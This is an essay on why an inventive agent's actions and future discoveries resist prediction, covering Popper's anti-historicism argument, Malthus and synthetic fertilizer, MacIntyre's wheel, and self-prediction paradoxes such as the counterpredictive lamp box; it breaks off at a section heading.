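# Why an inventive agent's actions cannot be predicted, and what can still be known about them

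## What is being predicted, by whom, and under what conditions

An inventive agent is a person, organization or machine that can come up with theories and techniques nobody had before. Philosophers of science and, more recently, AI researchers have asked how far such an agent's actions can be predicted. The philosopher Karl Popper (1902–1994) argued that nobody can predict the future growth of knowledge. Writers on AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the aims their designers intend, argue that an observer cannot predict the exact actions of a more capable agent, even when the observer knows its goal. Neither argument rules out all prediction.

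### Malthus and the fertilizer

In 1798 the English cleric Thomas Robert Malthus argued that population would always outrun gains in resources per head, until a lack of food stopped further growth. McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, reads this as a prediction of mass starvation and uses it to illustrate how new knowledge makes forecasts fail. The starvation did not happen, and the world now supports more than 8 billion people, in large part because of chemistry that Malthus had no way of knowing about.

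Crops need nitrogen, but they cannot use the form that makes up most of the air. For millennia, farmers depended on the small usable stock in soil and manure. In 1908 the German chemist Fritz Haber developed a process for turning atmospheric nitrogen into ammonia, which plants can use, and Carl Bosch then scaled it up for industry. *How many people does synthetic fertilizer feed?* (Our World in Data, 2017) estimates that about half of humanity now depends on fertilizer made this way. *World population fed by synthetic nitrogen fertilizers* (Our World in Data, 2026) puts the share at zero in 1900, 44% in 2000 and 48% in 2008. These figures are rough because better crop varieties, irrigation and machinery raised yields over the same decades, and nobody can cleanly separate the contributions.

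Malthus's case is instructive because he reasoned fairly well. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, reconstructed English wages, population and productivity from 1250 to 1870. Between 1300 and 1450 plague halved the population, and real wages rose substantially. The population then recovered and wages fell, and by 1630 the economy was almost exactly where it had been in 1300. Over those three centuries, nothing except population seemed to make a lasting difference to wages.

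But Bouscasse and colleagues also found that productivity began to grow around 1600, at about 2% a decade. So Malthus was writing nearly two hundred years after the pattern he described had started to weaken. He could hardly have seen this in the wages of his own time, because rapid population growth was holding them flat. His forecast was good for the England of 1500 but already somewhat out of date when he made it. Synthetic fertilizer added to slower improvements that were already well under way.

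### Five things a forecaster may try to predict

A century after Malthus, the chemist William Crookes forecast the same problem much more accurately, though not in every respect. In *Address of the President before the British Association* (1898), Crookes calculated that even if every wheat-growing country expanded its fields to the limit, the extra harvest would feed the growing number of bread-eaters only until 1931. Fertilizer could raise the yield of existing fields, but its one large source, the nitrate beds of Chile, would last perhaps four years at the rate required. Crookes nevertheless expected chemists to avert the famine by taking nitrogen from the air. He proposed burning the air with electricity, and estimated that with cheap power from Niagara Falls, a ton of nitrate would cost £5, against £7 10s. for Chilean nitrate.

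Chemists did learn to take nitrogen from the air within about ten years, but the main industrial process turned out to be Haber's, which makes ammonia and does not burn the air. Whether Crookes was right therefore depends on which of his predictions we judge. Someone in 1898 might have tried to predict any of at least five different things.

| What the forecaster predicts | Example from 1898 | What would settle it |
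| --- | --- | --- |
| The exact act | Which experiment Haber will run on a given day | Haber's laboratory notebook |
| The result | Farmers will have enough nitrogen in 1931 | Harvests and prices in 1931 |
| A probability distribution over acts | Odds on each route chemists might take: electric burning, some other known reaction, something else | The forecaster's record over many such cases |
| That some discovery will come | Somebody will find a cheap way to fix nitrogen | A working process |
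| What the discovery will be | A description of Haber's process, good enough to build from | Comparison with the process itself |

Someone can predict one of these without being able to predict the others. A good rock-paper-scissors player chooses moves at random, each a third of the time. An opponent who knows this has the exact probability distribution but still cannot predict the next move. Crookes predicted a result and the coming of a discovery, but not what the discovery would be, and certainly not anyone's exact acts. In most cases, though, someone who knows the act and enough about how the world responds to it can work out the result.

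To assign probabilities to an agent's possible acts, a forecaster first has to list them, and an inventive agent may do something that isn't on the list. The forecaster can add a single entry for "something else", but that entry doesn't indicate what to prepare for.

### Agents, aims and models of the world

In this report, an agent is anything that selects actions to bring something about, and that something is its aim. A world model is a description of which states the world can be in and how actions change them. Its state space is the set of all states it can represent.

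The simple version of the model that Bouscasse and colleagues fitted to English history can serve as an example. It has a fixed amount of land Z, a number of workers L, and a productivity level A, which stands for how much people can get out of given land and labor. The real wage W is then

W = (1 − α) A (Z / L)^α

where α, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much land matters to production. Now add an agent: a parish council that wants to keep wages up, and that can do only two things, bring settlers in or send people away. A state of this little world is a pair of numbers, L and A. The state space is every such pair, and the world model is the formula together with the rule that the council's actions change L and leave A alone.

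If α is one half, a value chosen for easy arithmetic, wages rise by about 41% when the council sends half the workers away and fall by about 29% when the number of workers doubles. Within the model, one can also prove that the council can raise wages only by reducing the population. The proof is valid and covers every state in the space.

Then somebody in the parish works out how to make fertilizer. The model can partly account for this, because a better technique raises A. For wages to hold steady while the population doubles, A has to rise by 41%. That takes about 175 years at 2% a decade, England's rate between 1600 and 1800, and about 70 years at 5% a decade, its rate in the nineteenth century. But the model doesn't explain *why* A changed. Bouscasse and colleagues call productivity growth in their own estimates "just a measure of our ignorance".

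An invention can change not only the value of a variable but also the formula that turns states into wages. Steam power freed energy production from its dependence on land, so the three economists had to let α itself change to describe England after 1760. Some effects of an invention are missing from the state space altogether. For example, fertilizer washes into rivers, which the parish model doesn't include.

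### Where the forecaster stands

Crookes's forecast influenced the events that followed it, whereas an astronomer can publish the date of an eclipse without affecting the moon. According to Hydro's *1900 on the brink of famine*, the German company BASF was among those that took up the electrical route after 1898, with slow progress and some complete halts, and by 1903 people in Norway were trying to produce the invention Crookes had called for. McDonough makes a similar point about Karl Marx, whose account of how capitalism would collapse was available to any capitalist who wanted to prevent the collapse.

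Forecasters also differ in how capable they are compared with the agent they are forecasting. An observer who knows less than the agent may be able to predict the result of its actions but not the actions themselves, a situation alignment writers call Vingean uncertainty. The forecaster may also be the agent, as when a scientist tries to predict what their own research will find.

### Conditional predictions and prophecies

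Popper argued against a doctrine he called historicism, which holds that the social sciences should predict the course of history as astronomers predict eclipses. Part of his reply was to distinguish conditional predictions, of the form "if X happens, Y will follow", from unconditional prophecies, of the form "Y will happen". Conditional predictions include "if the kettle gets hot enough, the water will boil" and "if goods are short, prices are controlled and nobody punishes offenders effectively, a black market will develop".

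Popper held that conditional predictions are the normal product of natural science, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains, and that scientists reach a prophecy only by adding a further premise:

- If X happens, Y will follow.
- X is happening, or will happen.
- Therefore Y will follow.

A doctor who has diagnosed scarlet fever reasons this way when telling the patient to expect a rash. The middle line is easy to vouch for over a few days, but it is usually the weak point over a century, because somebody has to guarantee that the conditions will hold for the whole period.

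Astronomers can predict eclipses. Popper's explanation was that the solar system is "well isolated, stationary, and recurrent". It is isolated because immense empty space separates it from other bodies that might disturb it. It is stationary because the arrangement of the sun and planets, and how they act on one another, stays much the same over the period of the forecast. It is recurrent because the bodies return to similar positions, so old records are a guide to new events. Popper thought that such systems were rare. The life cycles of plants and animals come close if one ignores evolution. Human societies sometimes repeat themselves (he gave the rise of new tyrannies as an example), but he thought the most striking developments in history do not repeat, partly because scientific discoveries create situations unlike any before them.

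Malthus's argument contains a conditional prediction that has held up rather well: if population grows and productivity does not, wages will fall. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that population growth was still holding down English wages in the eighteenth century, after productivity had begun to rise. Malthus's premise that productivity would stay flat was the one that failed. Productivity had been flat for three centuries, but this was a trend rather than a law, and as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes in setting out Popper's view, a trend can reverse when the conditions that gave rise to it change.

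Social forecasting can still succeed over short periods and under known conditions. McDonough gives the example of an economist who predicts that a precisely specified tax cut will produce growth of 2–3% over the next twelve months, "barring catastrophes". The prediction depends heavily on that condition.

### Shielding conditions

In *Nomological machines and the laws they produce*, a chapter of her book *The Dappled World*, the philosopher of science Nancy Cartwright (1999) gives a full account of what such phrases stand for. She argues that regularities exist only where something produces them, and she calls that something a nomological machine, from the Greek *nomos*, law. It is a "fixed (enough) arrangement of components, or factors, with stable (enough) capacities" which, in a stable enough environment and with repeated operation, gives rise to regular behavior. People build some of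 these machines, such as batteries, while others, such as the planetary system, occur naturally.

When a single planet orbits the sun, the components are two masses, M and m, at a distance r. Their relevant capacity is to attract each other with a force of GMm/r², where G is a constant. Newton could derive the elliptical orbit that Kepler had observed from these, but only by assuming that no other massive body was near and nothing else disturbed the motion. Conditions like these, called shielding conditions, keep outside influences away so that the regularity holds.

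Predictions can fail when the shielding is incomplete, as astronomers found with Uranus. Its orbit departed from the path they had calculated, and Adams and Le Verrier independently worked out where an unknown planet would have to be to cause the discrepancy. Observers in Berlin then found Neptune there. The physicist Richard Feynman used the episode to show how a correct law can lead to new discoveries. Cartwright instead uses it to show that the mistake lay in the description of the machine, which left out something that was acting on it. They disagree about the status of laws, but on both readings the calculated orbit was only as accurate as the list of bodies used to calculate it.

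Cartwright states the general form of the proviso in her *Introduction* to a later discussion of the book. She argues that even the best physical theories support their predictions only if they have terms for everything that occurs. In the vocabulary used above, the predictions hold while events stay inside the state space. Experimenters enforce this condition by screening out whatever they do not know how to model, and the regularity is unreliable where the screening is poor.

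Her account also leaves room for invention, which is where it bears most directly on Malthus. A capacity, in Cartwright's sense, has no single characteristic effect. The repulsion between two electrons normally pushes them apart, but in a suitably shaped container, with a magnetic field that bends the path of one of them into a side chamber, it can leave them closer together than they started. Taxes normally raise prices, but in a model economy where two goods affect each other in both production and consumption, a tax on one of them can lower its price. In both examples the capacities are the same and only the arrangement is new. Cartwright calls this "the key to how scientific invention is possible".

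Haber likewise broke no law of chemistry. Nitrogen could always combine with hydrogen to form ammonia, and he worked out a new arrangement in which it did so on a useful scale. He was one of the people the food supply had to feed, so the arrangement came from inside human society, whereas the pull of Neptune reached Uranus from outside. No planet can rearrange the solar system, so the shielding conditions used in astronomy concern only outside influences. They leave open what happens to a regularity when something inside the arrangement can invent.

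## Popper's argument that future knowledge cannot be predicted

Popper thought that the inventors inside a society defeat any long-range forecast of its history. He had worked out the main arguments of *The Poverty of Historicism* by 1935, but in his view they showed only that historicism was "a poor method". In the preface he wrote for the book in 1957 he claimed to have gone further and refuted it "for strictly logical reasons", as the blogger naimisha_forest recounts in *Can we predict the future course of history?* The refutation has five steps:

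1. The growth of knowledge, meaning the arrival of theories, concepts and techniques that nobody had before, strongly affects human history.
2. No rational or scientific method can predict how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of human history.
4. So there can be no theory of history that resembles theoretical physics and yields historical predictions.
5. So historicists are aiming at something impossible, and historicism collapses.

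Steps one and two are premises, and Popper infers the rest from them. He immediately adds that the argument rules out predictions of historical developments only "to the extent to which they may be influenced" by new knowledge. It does not rule out conditional predictions.

Popper's main target was Marx. According to McDonough, Marx predicted that every society must pass from feudalism through capitalism to socialism and then communism, without skipping a stage. The socialist revolution should come first in England, which was then the most advanced capitalist country. This forecast covers many generations, during which people will learn a great deal that Marx did not know.

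### The short defence of step two

The argument depends mostly on step two, which Popper found "convincing in itself". He defended it in one sentence, arguing that if human knowledge grows at all, "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". naimisha_forest gives the internet as an example. If someone in 1957 had had a clear idea of the internet and how it would work, that idea would have been part of the knowledge of 1957. Popper accepted that his sentence was not a logical proof. Elsewhere he offered a formal proof about whether a predictor can foresee its own results.

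We can nevertheless turn the sentence into something close to a proof. Suppose a chemist knows today that her colleagues will know tomorrow that a certain catalyst speeds up a certain reaction. People can know only what is true, so the catalyst must speed up the reaction. The chemist can infer this herself, so she already knows it today, and it is not new knowledge.

The same reasoning works for degrees of confidence. Since *p* is true in every case where the colleagues come to know it,

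P(*p*) ≥ P(the colleagues will know *p*).

Anyone who is confident about what a discovery will be must also be confident that it is true. For example, a forecaster who is 90% sure that chemists will establish *p* must already be at least 90% sure of *p*, because chemists can establish *p* only if it is true.

Popper's argument still allows some predictions about future knowledge. Someone who sends a water sample away for testing can know that they will learn by Friday *whether* the water contains lead. They can also know that researchers will discover something this year. Neither prediction requires knowing in advance what the test or the research will find.

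A more serious gap in the proof concerns the word "knowledge". Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* takes Popper to mean, roughly, whatever people accept as part of science, mathematics and other disciplines. On this reading the proof fails, because people sometimes accept things that are false. A forecaster could understand a theory and predict that chemists will adopt it, while thinking it mistaken. To rule this out, Popper needs a reason why nobody can even state the theory in advance.

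### Predicting the wheel

The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre supplied such a reason in *After Virtue*. In chapter 8, he attacks the claim that managers and social scientists have expert powers of prediction. According to The North American Anglican's *Secular Stories Part 3*, MacIntyre named four sources of unpredictability in human affairs. Three are the choices people have yet to make, the game-like way they respond to one another, and accident. The fourth is "radical conceptual innovation". His example is the wheel, whose invention nobody could have predicted because predicting it would have meant inventing it.

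Someone living before the wheel was invented might predict that one will appear within ten years. The listeners don't know what a wheel is, so the forecaster has to describe it as a flat disc with a hole in the middle and a rod through the hole that supports a load while the disc turns. The listeners could then build one, because the forecaster has already given them the idea that was predicted for later.

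The example shows that anyone who can fully describe a new concept already has it. This fills the gap in the short defence, because it is about understanding an idea, whether or not the idea is true. Even someone who predicts that other people will adopt a foolish theory must already have the theory to say which one it is.

But this applies only to predicting an invention fully. The same forecaster could have said that people would find an easier way to move heavy stones, which describes what the invention does without explaining how to build it. Mises Wire mentions that in the early twentieth century some people predicted television without understanding how to make a television set.

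The wheel also suits MacIntyre's argument unusually well, because anyone who understands a description of it can more or less build one. That isn't true of Haber's process. In 1898, Crookes had all the concepts he needed to predict that chemists would one day combine nitrogen directly with hydrogen, cheaply and on an industrial scale. Making that prediction would still have left him far from inventing the process, because he would not have known which conditions made it work.

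MacIntyre's argument applies in full to discoveries in which people form a concept that nobody had before. When a discovery instead shows which of several describable possibilities works, a forecaster can list the possibilities beforehand and put odds on them. Many discoveries involve both. Chemists first isolated nitrogen in 1772, so nobody in 1700 could have asked how to fix it, let alone guessed the answer.

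### Is step two true only by definition?

The journalist Samuel Brittan wrote in 2005, in praise quoted by the publisher Routledge, that *The Poverty of Historicism* disposes of futurology because the future depends on new knowledge "which by definition we do not have today". Mises Wire considers this appeal to definition a fallacy. Popper defines future knowledge as knowledge that people will have later and do not have now. It follows that nobody has it now, but the definition does not show how much of it there will be.

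The article compares Popper to a professor who warns a class before a multiple-choice exam that they will get some questions wrong, because nobody can know the answer to a question whose answer they don't know. That reason is true, but it doesn't show that the exam contains any questions whose answers the students don't know. In the same way, the definition of future knowledge leaves open whether people will ever learn something that nobody had predicted. If somebody in 1898 had correctly described Haber's process, it would not have counted as future knowledge, and Popper's statement would still have been true.

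This objection succeeds against the claim to have refuted historicism by logic alone, but it does less damage to the argument as a whole. Popper's sentence is conditional on the growth of human knowledge. Only experience can show that knowledge grows, and Mises Wire agrees that it does show this, since people have learned an enormous amount that nobody anticipated and will probably go on doing so. Popper's argument then has one logical premise and one empirical premise, and most good arguments about history have at least one empirical premise.

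Gilbert makes a related criticism in *On an argument for the impossibility of prediction in the social sciences*. Popper, the philosopher Peter Winch and others reason that important social developments depend on "original acts", which nobody can predict in much detail. Gilbert argues that one version of the claim about prediction is false, because original acts are in principle predictable in the relevant way. In Gilbert's view, another version is sound, but only with a special definition of "original act", and social developments do not depend on original acts in that sense. Gilbert also argues that it is possible for a person or a scientific community to predict their own original acts.

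The special definition, which counts an act as original only if nobody has described it beforehand, might exclude acts that matter just as much as those it includes. In the history of fertilizer, for example, suppose an unknown chemist had written out Haber's method in 1907 and left it in a drawer. Haber's work in 1908 would no longer have been original in this sense, but farmers would have gained just as much from it, because the growth of the food supply depended on the process and its use, not on whether somebody had described it first.

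A defender of Popper could reasonably reply that the chemist with the drawer also had the idea for the first time at some point, and that nobody could have described it in full before then. The same is true of every idea, and the drawer example only changes the date of that first moment from 1908 to 1907.

Even so, Gilbert's criticism shows that Popper's five steps leave out the delay between an idea and its effects. Haber had his process in 1908, but its effect on the food supply grew over the rest of the century. An observer in 1910 who understood the process knew the main new idea behind one of the century's largest changes, but would have needed to foresee much else to predict the change itself. Where ideas take decades to spread, many of the discoveries that will shape the near future have already been made, and Popper's argument gives no reason to think their effects are unpredictable.

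### How much a forecast can say

A forecaster can predict a discovery in more or less detail without describing it fully, but each added detail may turn out to be wrong. If a detailed forecast D implies a general forecast G, then P(D) ≤ P(G). The table shows how quickly confidence can fall as each line adds a detail to the one above. Its percentages are invented to make the arithmetic easy.

| Forecast in 1898 | Chance of this detail, if the lines above are right | Chance of the whole forecast |
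| --- | --- | --- |
| Someone will find a cheap new source of usable nitrogen | 90% | 90% |
| It will be the air | 80% | 72% |
| The process will make ammonia | 30% | about 22% |
| It will do so under high pressure, with an iron catalyst | 5% | about 1% |

The safest forecast is also the least useful. A government could have done little with the forecast on the top line except worry less about famine, whereas a chemical company could have learned what to try from the forecast on the bottom line. A forecaster can therefore be right about the future of science fairly often and still give nobody much to act on. How often forecasters have been right is a separate, empirical question.

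A prediction can't be made at any odds, however low, if the concepts needed to state it don't exist yet. A version of the table written in 1700 would have stopped at something like "farmers will find a better fertilizer than manure". Nobody could have added the line about ammonia, even at odds of one in a million, because nobody had the concepts to write it.

A forecaster cannot predict future knowledge by studying what researchers are currently trying to find out. Louis Pasteur was studying chicken cholera when he happened to inoculate some birds with a weakened culture. They fell ill and recovered, and later a fresh culture that should have killed them did them no harm. Pasteur then changed the direction of his research. Knowing his original questions would have been little help in predicting the protective inoculation he found.

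The physicist David Deutsch, an admirer of Popper, restated the argument in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). According to Times Higher Education's review of the book, Deutsch calls a forecast a prediction if it draws rationally on present knowledge, and a prophecy if it rests on an inability to imagine future knowledge. Popper had used the words differently. For example, he called the forecast of an eclipse a prophecy, but it can be a prediction by Deutsch's definition, because astronomers already have the knowledge it requires and new inventions are unlikely to alter the moon's path before then.

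Deutsch's version has the advantage of identifying the forecaster's mistake. Someone who cannot imagine new knowledge usually assumes that people will keep using existing techniques, as Malthus did. This tends to make forecasts too gloomy about problems that people want to solve. It can also make forecasts too cheerful, since a forecaster who can't imagine synthetic fertilizer can't foresee the harm it will do to rivers.

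### From new knowledge to the course of history

Popper gave much less attention to his other premise, that the growth of knowledge strongly affects history. McDonough points out that this premise is about *human* knowledge, while step two is about *scientific* knowledge. The argument is valid only if both steps are about the same kind of knowledge.

McDonough uses the gap to defend the German thinker Oswald Spengler, who wrote *The Decline of the West* and claimed to grasp the destiny of whole cultures intuitively. Perhaps scientific discoveries change only the surface of life, and somebody with the right kind of wisdom can foresee the rest. One of McDonough's examples is a woman called Mary, who keeps wrecking her relationships. A psychiatrist helps her see that she is afraid of intimacy. A year later, a few days before her wedding, she gets on a bus and disappears for a week. Someone who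 knew her well could have predicted that her new self-knowledge would make no difference.

Mary's case shows that new knowledge doesn't always change what people do, but Popper's argument doesn't require that it always does. The argument works equally well if its first step covers only scientific knowledge, which has plainly changed history through antibiotics and fertilizer. Popper also allows for forecasts about whatever science does not affect. McDonough replies that Popper has given no reason to think science can affect the destiny of a culture. That is a fair logical point, but a follower of Spengler must still correctly identify what no discovery will affect over several centuries. Malthus would have wrongly included the food supply, which fertilizer later increased.

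Step one raises a different problem for Popper because it is a claim about where history is going. His argument requires new knowledge to keep shaping events. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his reason for expecting this is that it has done so in the past and that all the evidence suggests the connection is growing stronger. This is a trend, and Popper held that nobody can base a prediction on a trend, so his refutation of historicism seems to rely partly on historicist reasoning.

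The best repair is to make the conclusion conditional. If people keep making discoveries that matter, nobody can forecast the parts of history that depend on them. Popper allowed this kind of statement, but it no longer shows that historical prophecy is impossible in every case, because a society might stop making discoveries.

A government might even try to make its society predictable by suppressing invention. *The Beginning of Infinity* contrasts open societies such as Athens, where criticism and innovation flourish, with closed ones such as Sparta, which suppress change. A closed society should be easier to forecast. In Cartwright's terms, its rulers are trying to shield it against its own inventors. MacIntyre, as quoted in The North American Anglican, thought the project of creating a "wholly or largely predictable society" was doomed and would produce rigidity and inefficiency. He added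 that such a project can last a long time before it fails, as the victims of Auschwitz and the Gulag could tell us.

Popper infers from both premises that nobody can predict the future course of history. This follows if "the course of history" means everything important that will happen, but not if it means any part of what will happen. Mises Wire makes this point about Marxism, noting that we might be unable to foresee most of what is coming and still know that capitalism is doomed. Popper could answer that new knowledge may influence whether capitalism survives, so the prediction falls within his limit.

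But even with that limit, his argument is too broad. New knowledge strongly influenced whether farmers would have enough nitrogen in 1931, yet Crookes predicted the result because several different discoveries would have led to it. When many possible inventions have the same effect, a forecaster can predict the effect without knowing which of them people will make. Crookes already knew of one possible route, so the counterexample is modest, but it shows that an outcome can be influenced by new knowledge and still be predictable.

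In the parish model of wages, with land and population fixed, the wage W rises in proportion to productivity A. A forecaster who expects A to keep growing by 2% a decade can predict that wages will be about 22% higher in a century without knowing what people will invent. The forecast requires only the growth rate of A, and many different inventions would produce the same rate.

The formula fails when an invention changes more than A. Suppose new techniques make production less dependent on land, so that α falls from a half to a quarter. Doubling the population will then reduce wages by about 16%, but a forecaster using the old formula would predict 29%, even if they had predicted A perfectly.

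### Whether a theory of history needs predictions

Popper concludes that nobody can have a theory of history because nobody can predict it. He puts this conclusion in a weaker and a stronger form. The weaker form, which naimisha_forest quotes, is that there can be no scientific theory of historical development that serves as a basis for prediction. This follows almost immediately. The stronger form, in McDonough's summary, is that there can be no "theoretical history" analogous to theoretical physics. Popper needs a further premise about what makes a theory scientific to reach the stronger form.

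Several philosophers have accepted a premise of that kind. *Predictability and Explanation in the Social Sciences* (1972) argues that scientific explanation requires a certain type of predictability, that the things social scientists study lack it, and that attempts to explain them scientifically must therefore fail. Rosenberg (1993), in *Scientific innovation and the limits of social scientific prediction*, likewise holds that additions to scientific knowledge must survive tests of their predictions. Rosenberg concedes that philosophers have not managed to state this requirement precisely. They have not settled, for example, whether "retrodiction", deriving facts about the past from a theory, counts for as much as predicting the future.

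That point matters for historians who want to be scientific without prophesying. naimisha_forest gives the example of Peter Turchin, who builds mathematical models of how societies change and tests them against historical data, an approach he calls cliodynamics. Turchin says he makes no unconditional forecasts and uses prediction only to find out which theories are correct. If success with past data counts as a real test, he could have a scientific theory of history even if Popper was entirely right about the future. If only new predictions count, he will have to find some that can be checked before new knowledge changes the conditions, which Popper's argument also allows.

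So the argument counts against historicists only so far as they make long-range, unconditional forecasts. Whether Marx made such forecasts is disputed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hudelson argued in 1980 that Marx did not confuse trends with laws, and that Popper had not shown laws of social development to be impossible or unknowable.

### Whether an outsider could predict our discoveries

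The "we" in Popper's sentence matters because people can predict what someone else will learn if they already know it themselves. A geometry teacher can predict that on Thursday a pupil will learn that the angles of a triangle add up to two right angles. The teacher can describe this knowledge completely without contradiction, because it will be new only to the pupil. A company with a secret process can similarly forecast what its competitors may eventually find.

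The short defence and the wheel example therefore show only that people cannot predict, in full, an idea that is new to them. They do not rule out a better-informed outsider predicting ideas that are new to us. Popper's formal proof has the same restriction, since it concerns a predictor's "own future results". His conclusion about history still holds because he was writing about human beings in general, and as far as anyone knows there is no more advanced civilization for us to consult.

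An outsider would also have to know more than the idea itself, because knowing the answer to a question isn't enough to predict whether other people will look for it or when they will find it. The teacher knows what the pupil will learn on Thursday partly because the teacher sets the timetable. The outsider would have to keep the forecast secret too, since publishing it would give people the idea earlier than predicted and by a different route.

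McDonough connects step two with Popper's belief that the world is not deterministic. Popper contrasted clocks, which are regular and explicable, with clouds, which are disorderly, and he thought that even clocks might be more like clouds than we suppose. In a cloudy world, even a well-informed outsider might fail to predict a discovery. But the wheel example would hold even in a world of perfect clocks. There, an outsider with enough information might calculate every mark that Haber was going to make in his notebook. If the outsider understood those marks, they would have correctly predicted Haber's discovery, but they would also have made it before he did. The argument rules out only that Haber's idea could still be new to someone who had predicted it.

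### The version that survives

The strongest form of Popper's argument that withstands these objections concerns a group of people at a particular time. Suppose a later event depends on an idea nobody in the group has had yet, and certain features of the event would be different if the idea were different. Then nobody in the group can work out those features in advance from the idea, because they would have to describe the part of the idea that those features depend on, and they would then already have that part.

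This part of the argument is a matter of logic, and it applies to a laboratory or a company as well as to the whole of humanity. The argument also needs the empirical premise that such ideas will keep coming and that important events will keep depending on them. The last four centuries are strong evidence for this premise, but they don't guarantee it. A forecaster can still predict that a discovery will come, along with any result that all the likely discoveries share. Malthus could have allowed for the possibility that farmers would learn to grow more on the same land, but he could not have worked out that they would do it with ammonia made from air, or what the ammonia would do to the rivers.

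## Why a predictor cannot foresee its own results

Popper also offered a formal proof that would apply even to a machine that never had an original idea. He published a first version in 1950, in a two-part paper on indeterminism in quantum and classical physics. A fuller version appeared in *The Open Universe*, which he had finished by 1962 but published only in 1982. In his 1957 preface, which naimisha_forest quotes, he concludes that no scientific predictor, "whether a human scientist or a calculating machine", can predict its own future results by scientific methods.

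Popper directed the proof against scientific determinism, the doctrine that someone with enough data about the present could use the laws of nature to calculate any future event as precisely as they liked. In 1814 the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace had imagined an intelligence that could do this for the whole universe. Popper put the intelligence inside the universe, where it has to be a physical thing, such as a computer. Its calculations take time, its memory takes up space, and its own workings are among the events it has to predict.

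### The argument from timing

Suppose a computer has to predict at nine o'clock exactly what its memory will contain at ten. It starts from a description of its present state and works out, step by step, what it will do until ten, including the steps it takes to make the prediction. If working out each step takes at least one step of calculation, and reading in the description takes time too, the computer can't finish the prediction before ten.

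Storage causes a similar difficulty. At ten o'clock the memory will hold both the prediction and the data behind it. If the data fill 1,000 digits, a digit-by-digit prediction of the whole memory would have to be at least 1,000 digits longer than itself. *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability* (Rummens and Cuypers, 2009) describes two of Popper's three arguments from 1950 as, roughly, that a physical predictor cannot describe its own describing and that it cannot contain enough information about itself. In *The Open Universe*, a review in the London Review of Books, the biologist John Maynard Smith rejects Laplace's picture for the related reason that no calculator smaller than the universe could hold the necessary information.

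The computer can often take shortcuts to predict its own results, though these arguments assume it can't. A calendar program can work out today which date it will display next Friday without going through everything it will do in between. Programmers can even write a short program that prints its own complete text. So the timing argument rules out a machine that predicts everything about itself, but a machine can still predict many particular results correctly.

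Popper extended the conclusion to whole societies by treating a community of scientists as one large predictor. That seems reasonable, since a community's calculations also take time, but the argument still shows only that a society cannot predict everything it will come to know. It doesn't settle whether the society could have predicted a particular discovery. MacIntyre's wheel is a better argument on that question.

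### The argument from Gödel

Popper's remaining argument from 1950 uses a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel proved in 1931. The theorem applies to any set of axioms that includes ordinary arithmetic and that a machine could list. If the axioms are consistent, meaning that they never lead to a contradiction, nobody can prove their consistency from those axioms alone.

Popper applied this to a computer's stock of information. Suppose someone asks the computer at ten o'clock whether the information it then has is consistent. By Gödel's theorem, it cannot settle the question from that information. Popper suggested that at nine o'clock the computer cannot predict whether it will be able to answer at ten. Printing an answer is a physical event, so this would be a physical event the computer could not predict.

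Rummens and Cuypers reply that the computer does not have to attempt the question. An engineer could build a better predictor that prints an error message whenever somebody asks it about mathematics. This predictor could easily predict at nine o'clock that it will print an error message at ten. They add that Popper seems to have admitted that his arguments were not fully convincing.

The reply works against Popper's example, but excluding mathematical questions doesn't solve the problem in general. Engineers could build a second machine that works through the consequences of the axioms and rings a bell if it ever finds a contradiction. Whether the bell will ever ring is a question about a physical object, but proving that it won't would also prove the axioms consistent. A predictor that excluded this question would therefore leave a physical event unpredicted.

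### The lamp that does the opposite

In *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will*, Takács describes a simpler case, adapted from the philosopher Richard Holton. A box has a red lamp and a blue lamp, and exactly one of them will light at noon. A supercomputer must predict which one, and announce its prediction at 11:59 by pressing a red or a blue button. The universe is deterministic, and the computer has a complete description of the box, all the laws of physics and as much computing power as it needs. But a simple circuit in the box detects which button the computer pressed and lights the other lamp at noon.

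The computer predicts which lamp will light by pressing a red or blue button, and the circuit then lights the lamp of the other color. Let P be the color of the button pressed and A the color of the lamp that lights. A correct prediction requires P = A, but the circuit ensures that A = not-P. Together these give P = not-P, which has no solution.

Extra computing power doesn't help. Ismael (2019) explains in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* that the computer's announcement helps determine which lamp lights. To predict the lamp, the computer first has to predict its own announcement, and whichever answer it reaches gives it a reason to change that answer. Better measurements don't help either. Dorst points out in *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability* that an engineer can build the box to tolerate small errors, for example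 with a lever that works anywhere within a certain range, so the computer may already have all the precision it needs.

The lamp is still easy to predict. Suppose the computer presses red by default whenever its calculation has no solution. Anyone who knows this can predict that the blue lamp will light. The computer could print that forecast on a slip of paper, and it would be correct as long as nobody fed the slip into the box, but the computer can't make the same forecast by pressing the button.

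The result also depends on how somebody has wired the box. With two buttons and two lamps, there are four possible wirings.

| Wiring | Lamp after pressing red | Lamp after pressing blue | Correct announcements |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always red | Red | Red | Red |
| Always blue | Blue | Blue | Blue |
| Lights the announced color | Red | Blue | Both |
| Lights the other color | Blue | Red | None |

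Rummens and Cuypers write the general case as P = f(P), where P is the prediction and f is the effect of announcing it on the event. They expect such equations usually to have no solution, which seems too pessimistic. Suppose a box has n buttons and n lamps, and pressing a button announces that the lamp with the same number will light. If somebody wired each button to a lamp chosen at random, the chance that no announcement would be correct is (1 − 1/n)^n. This is 25% for two lamps and rises towards about 37% as n grows, so in most cases at least one announcement would come true.

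The economist Herbert Simon found that election forecasts can come true in this way. Suppose a candidate would win 52% of the vote if nobody published a forecast, but loses a fifth of a point for every point a published forecast is above 50%. If a pollster publishes 52%, the candidate will get 51.6% and the forecast will be wrong. Publishing about 51.7% would give a correct forecast, because that figure already allows for its own effect.

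Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, objects that voters may react more abruptly. Suppose the candidate has 53% support but loses five points if a forecast names the candidate as the winner. Any forecast above 50% then leads to a vote of 48%, and any other forecast leads to 53%, so the pollster can't publish a correct figure. If the candidate lost only two points, a forecast of 51% would be correct.

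### Defying a forecast that nobody has announced

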